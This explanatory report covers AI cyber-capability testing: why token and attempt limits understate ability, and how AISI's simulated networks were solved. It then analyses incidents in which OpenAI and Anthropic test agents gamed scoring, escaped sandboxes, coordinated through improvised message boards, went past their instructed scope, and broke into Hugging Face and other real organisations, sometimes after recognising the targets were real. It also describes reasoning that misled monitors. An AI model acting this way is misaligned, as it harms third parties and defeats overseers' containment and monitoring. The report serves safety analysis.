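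A token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. A short test is therefore likely to miss the abilities that worry developers most, such as carrying out a long attack from beginning to end. On AISI's simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have seen every model fail and learned little about which ones were close to succeeding.

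AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the longest tasks it can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million raised the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. Using the smaller limit, AISI had previously found that the time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. If that pace held, the 2.8 doublings from 2 hours to 14 would take about 13 months, so a tester who kept to the smaller limit would notice the 14-hour ability that much later.

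That figure is rough, partly because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its hacking tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The effect of extra computing also varies by type of work. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, and an agent can easily check an exploit by running it to see whether it works.

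Even with larger testing budgets, it is hard to find the limit of what a model can do. In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the computing budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so steady improvement requires exponentially more computing. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of seven models on two simulated networks, found no budget at which the improvement stopped. If the success rate is still rising when testing ends, the developer knows that the score understates the model's ability but not by how much.

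Irregular has suggested a practical limit on the token budget for each attempt, which is the budget with the lowest cost per success. This cost is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number of successes. It starts high because short attempts nearly always fail, then falls, and eventually rises again as extra tokens go into attempts that have already gone wrong. An economical attacker would stop at the lowest point, though one with plenty of money might spend more.

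### Too few attempts

Even with a generous budget, a model may succeed only occasionally, and an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. A tester who makes only five attempts has a 77% chance of seeing only failures, and would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

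Both kinds of limit can apply at once. AISI gave the example of a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens that might reach 30% at 50 million. At 30%, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is 99.9%. Attempts at the larger budget cost AISI around $10 each on average, so twenty would cost about $200. A developer could see a few short attempts all fail, even though the model would almost certainly succeed for anyone willing to spend that much.

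Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. A 5% average could also come from a model that always solves the same one task in twenty and never the others, in which case more attempts would change nothing. Repeated attempts on a real network might also alert its owners. But someone searching for flaws in publicly available code can try as often as they like without anybody noticing.

Anthropic ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times to look for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000 in total. The most serious flaw it found was 27 years old and would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues pointed out that nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. The total for all the runs is a fairer measure of what the discovery cost.

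### Weak tools and worn-out tests

A model on its own can only produce text. To attack a network, it needs a harness, which is software that runs its commands, returns the results and tracks what it has tried. A poor harness can make a capable model look weak. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reported that when the consultancy Booz Allen set 18 models to break into a live network, only Claude Mythos completed the task. Other models then caught up when given a cheap harness. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". Booz Allen sells security services and has reason to emphasise threats, but this finding undermined its own ranking.

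A harness can also improve after the developer has finished testing. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives an early estimate of how much such additions improve a model. It reviews techniques such as giving a model tools, prompting it better, having it choose among several answers and training it briefly on extra examples. It compares them by how much more computing the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. That was more than five times as much for most techniques, and more than twenty times for some. Any extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures come from older models and particular benchmarks, so they can't simply be applied to a model like Mythos Preview. But they show why a test on release day can go out of date even if the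 model never changes, since users can keep finding better ways to use it for years.

Tests also become too easy as models improve. Mythos Preview did so well on most of Anthropic's existing hacking benchmarks that they could no longer measure its progress, so the researchers had it search for unknown flaws in real software. Once a model scores 100%, the next one can't score higher, however much better it is. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 94%. Those scores made the two look similar, but AISI later found a network that GPT-6 Astra could break into consistently and GPT-5.6 Sol could not break into at all.

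Scores can also understate a system's abilities because of factors outside the usual test design. Several agents may achieve more together than one can alone, and models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

### The UK's simulated networks, April to December 2026

AISI's simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges, were meant to be more realistic than short hacking puzzles. A model has to plan an attack, carry out many dependent steps and recover from its mistakes. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to take over The Last Ones, a 32-step range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

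The conditions were easy in some respects. AISI had deliberately left a weak route through the network, no security staff were defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial site, but it got stuck in the office computers, so the test did not show how it would handle the industrial equipment.

A careful developer could have concluded in April that the best models could take over a small, badly defended network once given access to it. AISI wrote that it could not be sure whether they could do the same to a well-defended one. But Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", although nobody had tested it on such a network. A developer could easily make the same mistake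 and build safeguards for a weaker model than the evidence justified.

Bowley took a more sceptical view of the April result, calculating in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that a human expert would do the same job more cheaply, quickly and reliably. The calculation was reasonable for April's prices and success rates, but it gave little reason to expect either to stay the same.

AISI soon tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With only ten attempts each, the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be luck. The success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of improvement, since no model had managed it before. A developer reassured by the April failure would have had to conclude that the result applied only to the version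 tested, and that an update needed its own tests even under the same name.

AISI also underestimated how fast models were improving at hacking. In November 2025 it estimated that models' time horizons on hacking tasks were doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded its projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Developers therefore had less time than planned to prepare safeguards for their next models.

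OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and it got the best result yet on The Last Ones. By then The Decoder was reporting that the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, matched the closed models of four to five months earlier on AISI's shorter hacking tasks but were further behind on the simulated networks. A developer who restricted access to a model could therefore expect to give defenders some time, but perhaps not much.

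AISI had meanwhile spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which represents the network of a company doing sensitive research and follows many standard defensive practices. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's authority on computer security, reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no planted route, so a model had to find its own way through. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. The median times and costs below come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

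| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Besides applying known techniques, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

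AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so the results describe what the models can do, not what an ordinary user can get from them. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in a test of attempts to get around its safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) details other important conditions of AISI's test. Nobody was monitoring the network for intruders, and it was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. AISI had also made a mistake in setting it up, which gave the models more access to internal systems than it intended. The models had no passwords, but they effectively started as attackers who already had a foothold.

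AISI described these results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A careful developer could conclude from them that the best models can work through a small, hardened network without help, at a price that allows many attempts. It was still unknown whether the models could get in from outside or stay hidden from people looking for them.

GPT-5.6 Sol was almost certainly much weaker than the Astra models on this range, but its failures don't prove that it would never succeed. AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. If its true success rate were 5%, it would still fail all of a dozen attempts 54% of the time.

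AISI also misjudged how long the test would stay difficult. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Because two models have succeeded on every attempt at Zero Energy, the success rate can't show whether the next model is better, though that model's speed and cost still can.

OpenAI had not relied on AISI's forecast. While GPT-6 Astra was still in development, OpenAI said it could not rule out its "Critical" level for hacking ability, an example of planning safeguards under uncertainty. One way a model can reach that level is by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI was already treating the Astra line as potentially very dangerous when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before its launch, and AISI's results supported the rating.

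Irregular, by contrast, found GPT-6 Astra capable of doing real damage but saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The two findings may be compatible, since there is no standard definition of "hardened" and AISI's mistake gave the models a head start. But a developer with only Irregular's report might have rated the model one level too low, and one with only AISI's might have overestimated what the model could do from outside a network.

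### When tests overstate ability

A test can also overstate how well a model would do at real work. If a benchmark asks for exploits of well-known flaws, the model may have read the solutions during training. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary by the software company noze on that model's launch, the model scored 100% on a benchmark called ExploitBench but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may have been harder, so memory might not explain the whole drop. But anyone who relied on the original score would have greatly overestimated the model's ability to exploit new flaws. Anthropic avoided this problem by testing Mythos Preview on undiscovered flaws, because nobody had written down the solutions.

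Another cause is that test ranges can lack obstacles found in real companies, such as staff and software watching for intruders. Irregular's tests suggest that models find it harder to evade these defenders than to break in. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, although it had improved considerably at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Being weak at evasion doesn't lower a model's score on a range without defenders.

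A model that finds a flaw may also be unable to exploit it. Mythos Preview discovered a serious bug in software that cloud providers use to keep customers' programs apart, but it could not produce a working exploit. In FFmpeg, a widely used video library, it found a 16-year-old flaw that Anthropic's researchers thought would be difficult to exploit. Counting discoveries therefore overstates how many successful attacks they would allow.

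Reliability matters less to an attacker than to a company defending its software. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, an attacker can discard nineteen failures and use the one exploit that works. A company that relies on the same model for security has to fix the flaws the model misses as well as those it finds. The model could therefore be a serious threat to the company without being reliable enough to replace its security team.

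## OpenAI's test agents break into Hugging Face (July 2026)

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. Agents in the test escaped their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Nobody had told them to. It was an incident rather than a near miss because Hugging Face was actually breached, even though this happened in testing and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

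OpenAI and a group of outside researchers published long reports on 26 August. The reports make it unusually easy to see who at OpenAI knew what and when, although OpenAI wrote its account after the event, as it did with GPT-4o.

### A hacking test with the safeguards off

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets software with a known flaw and must exploit it. To prove it succeeded, the agent hands in a "flag", a piece of data that the software protects. According to its technical report, OpenAI uses tests like this to find out what a model can do before deciding how to guard it. It ran them without the filters that block hacking requests in its products, because it can learn little about a model's ability when the model's answers are blocked. The sandbox was supposed to make up for the missing filters.

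According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents also ran without the product instructions that encourage models to stay within bounds, and without the second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. It ran them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. The wish to measure full ability explains why OpenAI left out the filters, which would have changed what the test measured. It does not explain why OpenAI left out the monitors, since a monitor that only reads would not have affected the measurement.

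About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to the public with its filters on.

### The break-in

OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, after pausing them to repair an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, with instructions to use only one specified flaw. They had no direct access to the internet, but they could reach the package service. On 8 July some agents got onto the internet through the service, and others began using it as a message board.

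On 10 July an agent found publicly exposed login credentials for Hugging Face accounts and posted them on the board. The next day agents started running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from having access to one part of the system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for other internal systems. A large fraction of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the outside researchers couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Agents were also attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and by 19 July they had full control of one cluster there.

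In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. Two of the researchers work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and looked mainly at events from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them free use of its models and could remove confidential details from their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and could not rule out that it had sometimes misled them. The message counts are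 fairly reliable because they come from a copy of the board itself, but claims about what the test agents were trying to achieve are less certain.

OpenAI wrote that the agents were looking for solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues thought that they mostly wanted to learn how the test would be scored. The two aims overlapped, and of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, an AI classifier found an interest in the scoring in 97 and an interest in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They didn't rely on this because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face largely to get around this check, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it, so they could have passed by handing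 in the flags.

### What the agents could do together

A message board can make a group of agents far more capable than any one of them. Suppose that an attack has four steps, and that an agent working alone has a 5% chance of managing each. Its chance of completing all four is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. Even if a hundred such agents try separately, the chance that any of them finishes is only about 0.06%. Now suppose that they share every success, so that once one agent has managed a step, all the others can start from there. The chance that at least one of the hundred manages a given step is

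1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

and the chance that the group completes all four is about 98%. The numbers are invented, and real agents don't share perfectly or fail independently. But a developer who had tested these agents one at a time would have seen almost nothing but failure, and could have sized the safeguards accordingly.

The real group shared its discoveries in much this way. One agent found the Hugging Face credentials, and others used them to get into the servers. Agents also took on different jobs. One with an unusually large computing budget handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the rest. A lone agent gains nothing from an experiment that ends its run, so only a group could do this kind of research.

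Wijk and colleagues found that once the attack had begun, over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined it. They concluded that the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, though they didn't have time to test this experimentally.

The agents were not especially well organised. They overwrote one another's work, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead. In the period the researchers studied, the agents never found the general way of fooling the scorer that they were looking for.

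### What OpenAI had assumed

The design of OpenAI's controls is the best evidence of what it believed before the break-in. In August, after the break-in, OpenAI wrote that the controls balanced security and usefulness "based on OpenAI’s understanding of the threat at the time". That statement doesn't estimate what the agents could do, but the controls imply at least three assumptions, all of which proved wrong.

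OpenAI assumed that the agents would stay separate. It put them in separate sandboxes but connected them to the same package service, which was not designed to keep users apart. An agent could leave a message there without special skill, using the permissions OpenAI had given it for installing packages. OpenAI had also trained its models to work in teams using an official tool. It later found rare cases in training where agents without the tool had improvised other ways to communicate, and it thinks this habit came from the teamwork training.

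OpenAI also assumed that the software around the sandbox would contain the agents. It said that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, but the agents found several previously unknown flaws in the package service and combined them. Testing a sandbox shows only that it withstood what the testers tried. Anthropic had reported in April that Mythos Preview escaped from a sandbox, which was a public hint that such testing might not be enough.

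The controls also relied on agents giving up when a task was impossible. ExploitGym's designers estimated that 30 to 40% of the target programs could not be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked, and OpenAI had given some of them far more computing time than its products allow.

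It had been reasonable to expect older models to give up. OpenAI said that its earlier systems tended to stop when they met the limits of a sandbox, while a newer one built for long tasks kept looking for a way past them, IT Brief New Zealand reported. In one internal test, staff told the newer model to report its results only on Slack, and it published them on a public website instead. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, attributed this to OpenAI having trained the model to keep going, so that it treated the sandbox as another obstacle. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* acknowledges that the company's tests before deployment had not captured these failures. Expecting the agents to give up was a mistake about their tendencies rather than their abilities. OpenAI paused access to the model when it saw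 the failures, so at least some of its staff had stopped assuming that agents give up.

### The warnings of May, June and early July

The first signs came from ordinary training, not from hacking tests. On 8 May an agent couldn't open the files it needed for a spreadsheet task. It tried to break through to the internet and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note on the package service asking whether anyone had a missing file, and others soon copied the idea. By 26 May agents had reached the internet. Staff then had three chances to understand what was happening.

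| Date | What staff saw | Who saw it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | An internal team | The significance never reached the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network during an ExploitGym run, and using the package service as a message board | Staff responding to a security alert | Advised that the run did not have to stop |
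| 5 July | The package service had crashed, and someone had taken administrator control of it | Staff responding to the outage | Took it offline, rebuilt it and closed the known routes; tests resumed on 7 July |

OpenAI's technical report gives no reason for the advice of 27 June. The agents were taking a hacking test, so the staff on call may have thought that some hacking was normal. On 5 July the responders did act, but they treated the problem as a software fault, which they repaired and reported to the software's maker. The impossible tasks, the persistent model and the shared service all remained, and agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

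According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or why it mattered, although an internal team had seen agents using it in late May. The company's technical report shows that the 27 June responders had also found the board, so two groups of staff had seen it by the time OpenAI restarted the tests.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) listed OpenAI's ignorance of the attack among the main findings.

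On 19 July a security alert about odd activity on the package service led OpenAI's staff to the ExploitGym runs, which they began to shut down within six hours. They still saw no connection to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and called Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

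By 27 June, people at OpenAI had seen that its agents could communicate, reach the internet and probe its internal network. By 5 July, they had also seen that agents could take over the package service. Nobody there seems to have foreseen that hundreds of agents would work together against an outside company. The simple model gave the developer a single belief, B, but people in a large company hold different beliefs, and the one that matters is held by whoever chooses the safeguards. On 7 July, that person's estimate of what the agents could do was lower than the evidence other people had would have supported. More testing would not have closed that gap, but telling that person about the existing evidence might have.

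OpenAI didn't reliably share what it knew with outsiders either. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that outside researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a disused German wiki. OpenAI admitted on 5 September that it had not made the episode public.

### Underestimated ability

Commentators have explained the break-in in three main ways, and the three-question test treats each of them differently.

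Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control hacked Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, as saying that powerful models can exploit flaws in ways "not explicitly anticipated by their developers". In iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, a specialist in this kind of software wrote that it was no great surprise that flaws can be combined, but "way more of a surprise" that agents are already so good at finding the combinations. Some safety experts concluded that OpenAI's models had reached the level of hacking ability the company calls critical, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

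OpenAI probably underestimated its agents, since its controls were suited to a weaker attacker, though no dated document confirms this. The agents' abilities were central to the accident. They had to find unknown flaws to get out and take over Hugging Face's servers, even though the credentials they started with were publicly available. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it cut off network access for this kind of work, locked away the research model and paused some of its training. That is good evidence that a correct estimate would have changed its decisions. However, staff who knew part of the truth let the run continue on 27 June, which is evidence against this.

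Calling this an underestimate is somewhat odd, though, because OpenAI was running the test to find out how well its models could hack, so it had no good basis for assuming that they couldn't hack their way out. Developers testing for a dangerous ability have to build the test environment before they know how secure it needs to be.

### Misalignment through reward hacking

OpenAI attributes much of the incident to misalignment, especially reward hacking. Its researchers reviewed the research model's training and found that cheating and probing of the surroundings had become more common during one training run. Some of this behavior had earned rewards. For example, an agent that was supposed to rebuild a piece of software obtained the original, copied it and received a high score. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, suspected that the key to the incident was that it had begun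 in training. Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that OpenAI had "severe misalignment problems".

Other experts disliked the newspaper coverage. "Was this really running amok? No," Alan Woodward told Scientific American. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once worked on safety for OpenAI as a contractor, called the coverage abysmal, according to ndurner's *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*. The word "rogue" does suggest rebellion or malice, whereas the agents were trying to pass a test. But misalignment requires only that the agents used methods OpenAI didn't want, and the evidence that they did is strong. Their instructions told them to use one specified flaw. Wijk and colleagues found agents writing in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. A few refused to take part for that reason, but such doubts very rarely stopped the others.

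The three questions are about ability, so in a pure case of misalignment the answer to the first would be no. If we ask them about the agents' tendencies instead, the answers are mostly yes. OpenAI had studied reward hacking for a decade and knew that its models cheated, but it doesn't seem to have expected them to go this far. The harm depended on that tendency, and a better estimate of it could have helped, since OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around the test.

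This explanation and the previous one can both be true. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had both the inclination and the ability to do so. The agent that tried to get online on 8 May lacked the ability, and nothing came of it. The agents that refused in July may have been capable enough but had no inclination to act.

### Neglect of ordinary security

The harshest critics say OpenAI neglected precautions that any security team would recognise. Mowshowitz described "total failures of its infrastructure and supervision", and OODA Loop's *What Happened* criticised "irresponsible decisions" in how OpenAI trained its models.

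Many of the facts support their argument. Before July, many of the agents shared a single set of credentials for the package service. The first message board required no hacking. OpenAI had monitors but didn't use them on the tests where trouble was most likely. It restarted those tests two days after discovering that agents had seized control of an internal system. When agents broke further into OpenAI's own network on 19 July, one of the flaws they used was already publicly known.

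Routine updates could not have fixed the flaws that nobody had discovered, but security engineers separate systems from one another because they expect some flaws to be unknown. OpenAI has said that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This shows that a warning was possible, but it probably overstates how effective the monitors are, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from this incident.

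If neglect is the right explanation, the case fails on the second and third questions. An agent didn't need surprising ability to write on a shared message board, and people who see a danger and let it continue haven't underestimated it. Neglect explains the events of 27 June well, but it is less convincing for the early stages, when OpenAI had little reason to expect an organised group of agents.

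Only one of OpenAI's three failed assumptions, the one about the supporting software, clearly underestimated the agents' ability. Connecting the agents through a shared service was poor design, and expecting them to give up was a mistake about their behaviour. As a group, the agents could do more than OpenAI had planned for, but the group formed through a channel that OpenAI's staff had already seen twice. Underestimation contributed to the accident and was probably the main reason the controls were weak in May. By 7 July, people's failure to pass on and act on what they knew mattered more.

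### The escape in September

OpenAI announced stronger controls on 18 August. On 20 September, another of its agents got past its network restrictions. This agent also ran on an internal research model, but its task had nothing to do with hacking: it had to work out from a few clues who had written a blog post. When the search tool OpenAI had provided didn't find the answer, the agent looked for other ways to search and found a gap that let it send questions to a public chatbot. It tested the connection by asking for the capital of France.

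Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the first such escape OpenAI had disclosed since tightening its controls. In the meantime, the company had admitted to dozens of other incidents from before 20 July, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia.

OpenAI noticed the September incident in about 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), whereas in July 11 days passed between the agents' first contact with the internet and the alert that exposed them. But the automatic shutdown then failed, and staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run by hand. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI又停训了* (2026) that the team was unsure for a while whether the run had stopped. Staff also discovered that agents had tried the same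 route before without setting off a serious enough alarm, and that one of the monitoring systems did not cover this training environment.

OpenAI's mistake this time was to overestimate its defences, not to underestimate its agents again. By September it knew that its agents would look for a way out and might find one, and it had rebuilt its defences on that basis. In terms of the simple model, B had gone up, but the safeguards couldn't hold a system of the level they were built for. The agent also needed less skill than its predecessors, since one overlooked gap was enough.

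OpenAI had learned a good deal from the July incident about monitoring its agents, but less about stopping them. The security writer Rosenquist (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training Again Due to Escaped AI*, blamed a lack of security experience and leadership at AI companies. That may be part of the reason, but the correction also addressed only part of the problem. After July, OpenAI could close the routes it knew agents had used, but it did not know what other routes they might find.

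OpenAI stopped running its most capable models, its second pause in less than three months. It said it would resume training only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked the system again itself. The September escape may not have been the only one. The research company Transluce said it had found signs of an OpenAI agent trying to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not answered Kahn's questions about this when his article appeared.

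## Anthropic's review of its own tests, and a cause that was reassigned

After OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests for anything similar. It found that its Claude models had also broken into the systems of real organisations. A mistake in the setup had left an internet connection open, so the models hadn't needed to escape from a sandbox. Anthropic at first blamed mainly the setup, but within six weeks it decided that the models' behaviour was also at fault.

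### The July review

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, covers 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. In six of them, a model gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations.

In all six runs, the model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a flag. The security company Irregular had built the test environment. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the two companies had misunderstood each other and the models could reach the internet. The instructions set no limits on where to look for the flag. As in OpenAI's test, the usual filters were off.

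Four of the runs used Claude Opus 4.7. The model failed to capture the flag, came across a real company with almost the same name as the invented one, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of that company's data. In each run it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but carried on.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. PyPI removed it within the hour, but fifteen outside systems had already run it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In the sixth run, an internal research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

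The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex flaws. By the time Anthropic published its review, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic judged the events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The company had told the models they were offline, and in most of their written reasoning the models described the real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without being told to.

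### A fourth incident and a new verdict

In August, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic noticed that its July search had missed a set of transcripts. They included an intrusion from January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

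Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the same four incidents, which spanned seven runs, and nothing else as serious. A model can make mistakes in such a review, though. When Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

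Anthropic changed its explanation in two steps. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, examined those faults in detail. One was biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic still called the open connection the immediate cause, but it regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

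Outsiders have not yet confirmed the new verdict for these four incidents. METR agreed to investigate them, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, but it appears to have published no findings by early December. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was more limited. It assessed Anthropic's August risk report using only the report itself, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication.

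### Replaying the transcripts with altered evidence

Anthropic tested whether the models attacked because they believed they were in a simulation. It cut a transcript at a chosen point, changed some of the evidence in it, and let the model continue from there many times. If the belief caused the attack, weakening the belief should have made the attack less likely.

Signs that the systems were real mostly didn't change what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic cut the transcript just before the model decided to publish the package, added such signs, and replayed it from there. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. Only a blunt statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even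 then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

Anthropic also showed each piece of evidence from the run, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run itself, the model's reasoning had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Anthropic asked the copies directly, whereas the original model could ignore the question, and did so in 27% of its actions. But it called the evidence simulated in the other 72%, so not addressing the question explains only part of the gap.

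Momentum may be part of the explanation. Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope into replays. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of them when the reminder came immediately before the model's next turn, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

The replays also undid the good news about the research model. Starting again from the moment when it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If every further ten actions brought a separate 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance that it would stop within 200 actions would be

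1 − (1 − 0.055)²⁰ ≈ 68%

But if a model that carries on once is likely to carry on again, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, failed to check whether it had permission to attack. It already knew that the company was real, so more evidence of that made no difference. When asked, it usually said it had permission. It touched the company's system in 69% of replays, but only 23% when a notice on the system forbade access, and none when the operator gave it a direct instruction.

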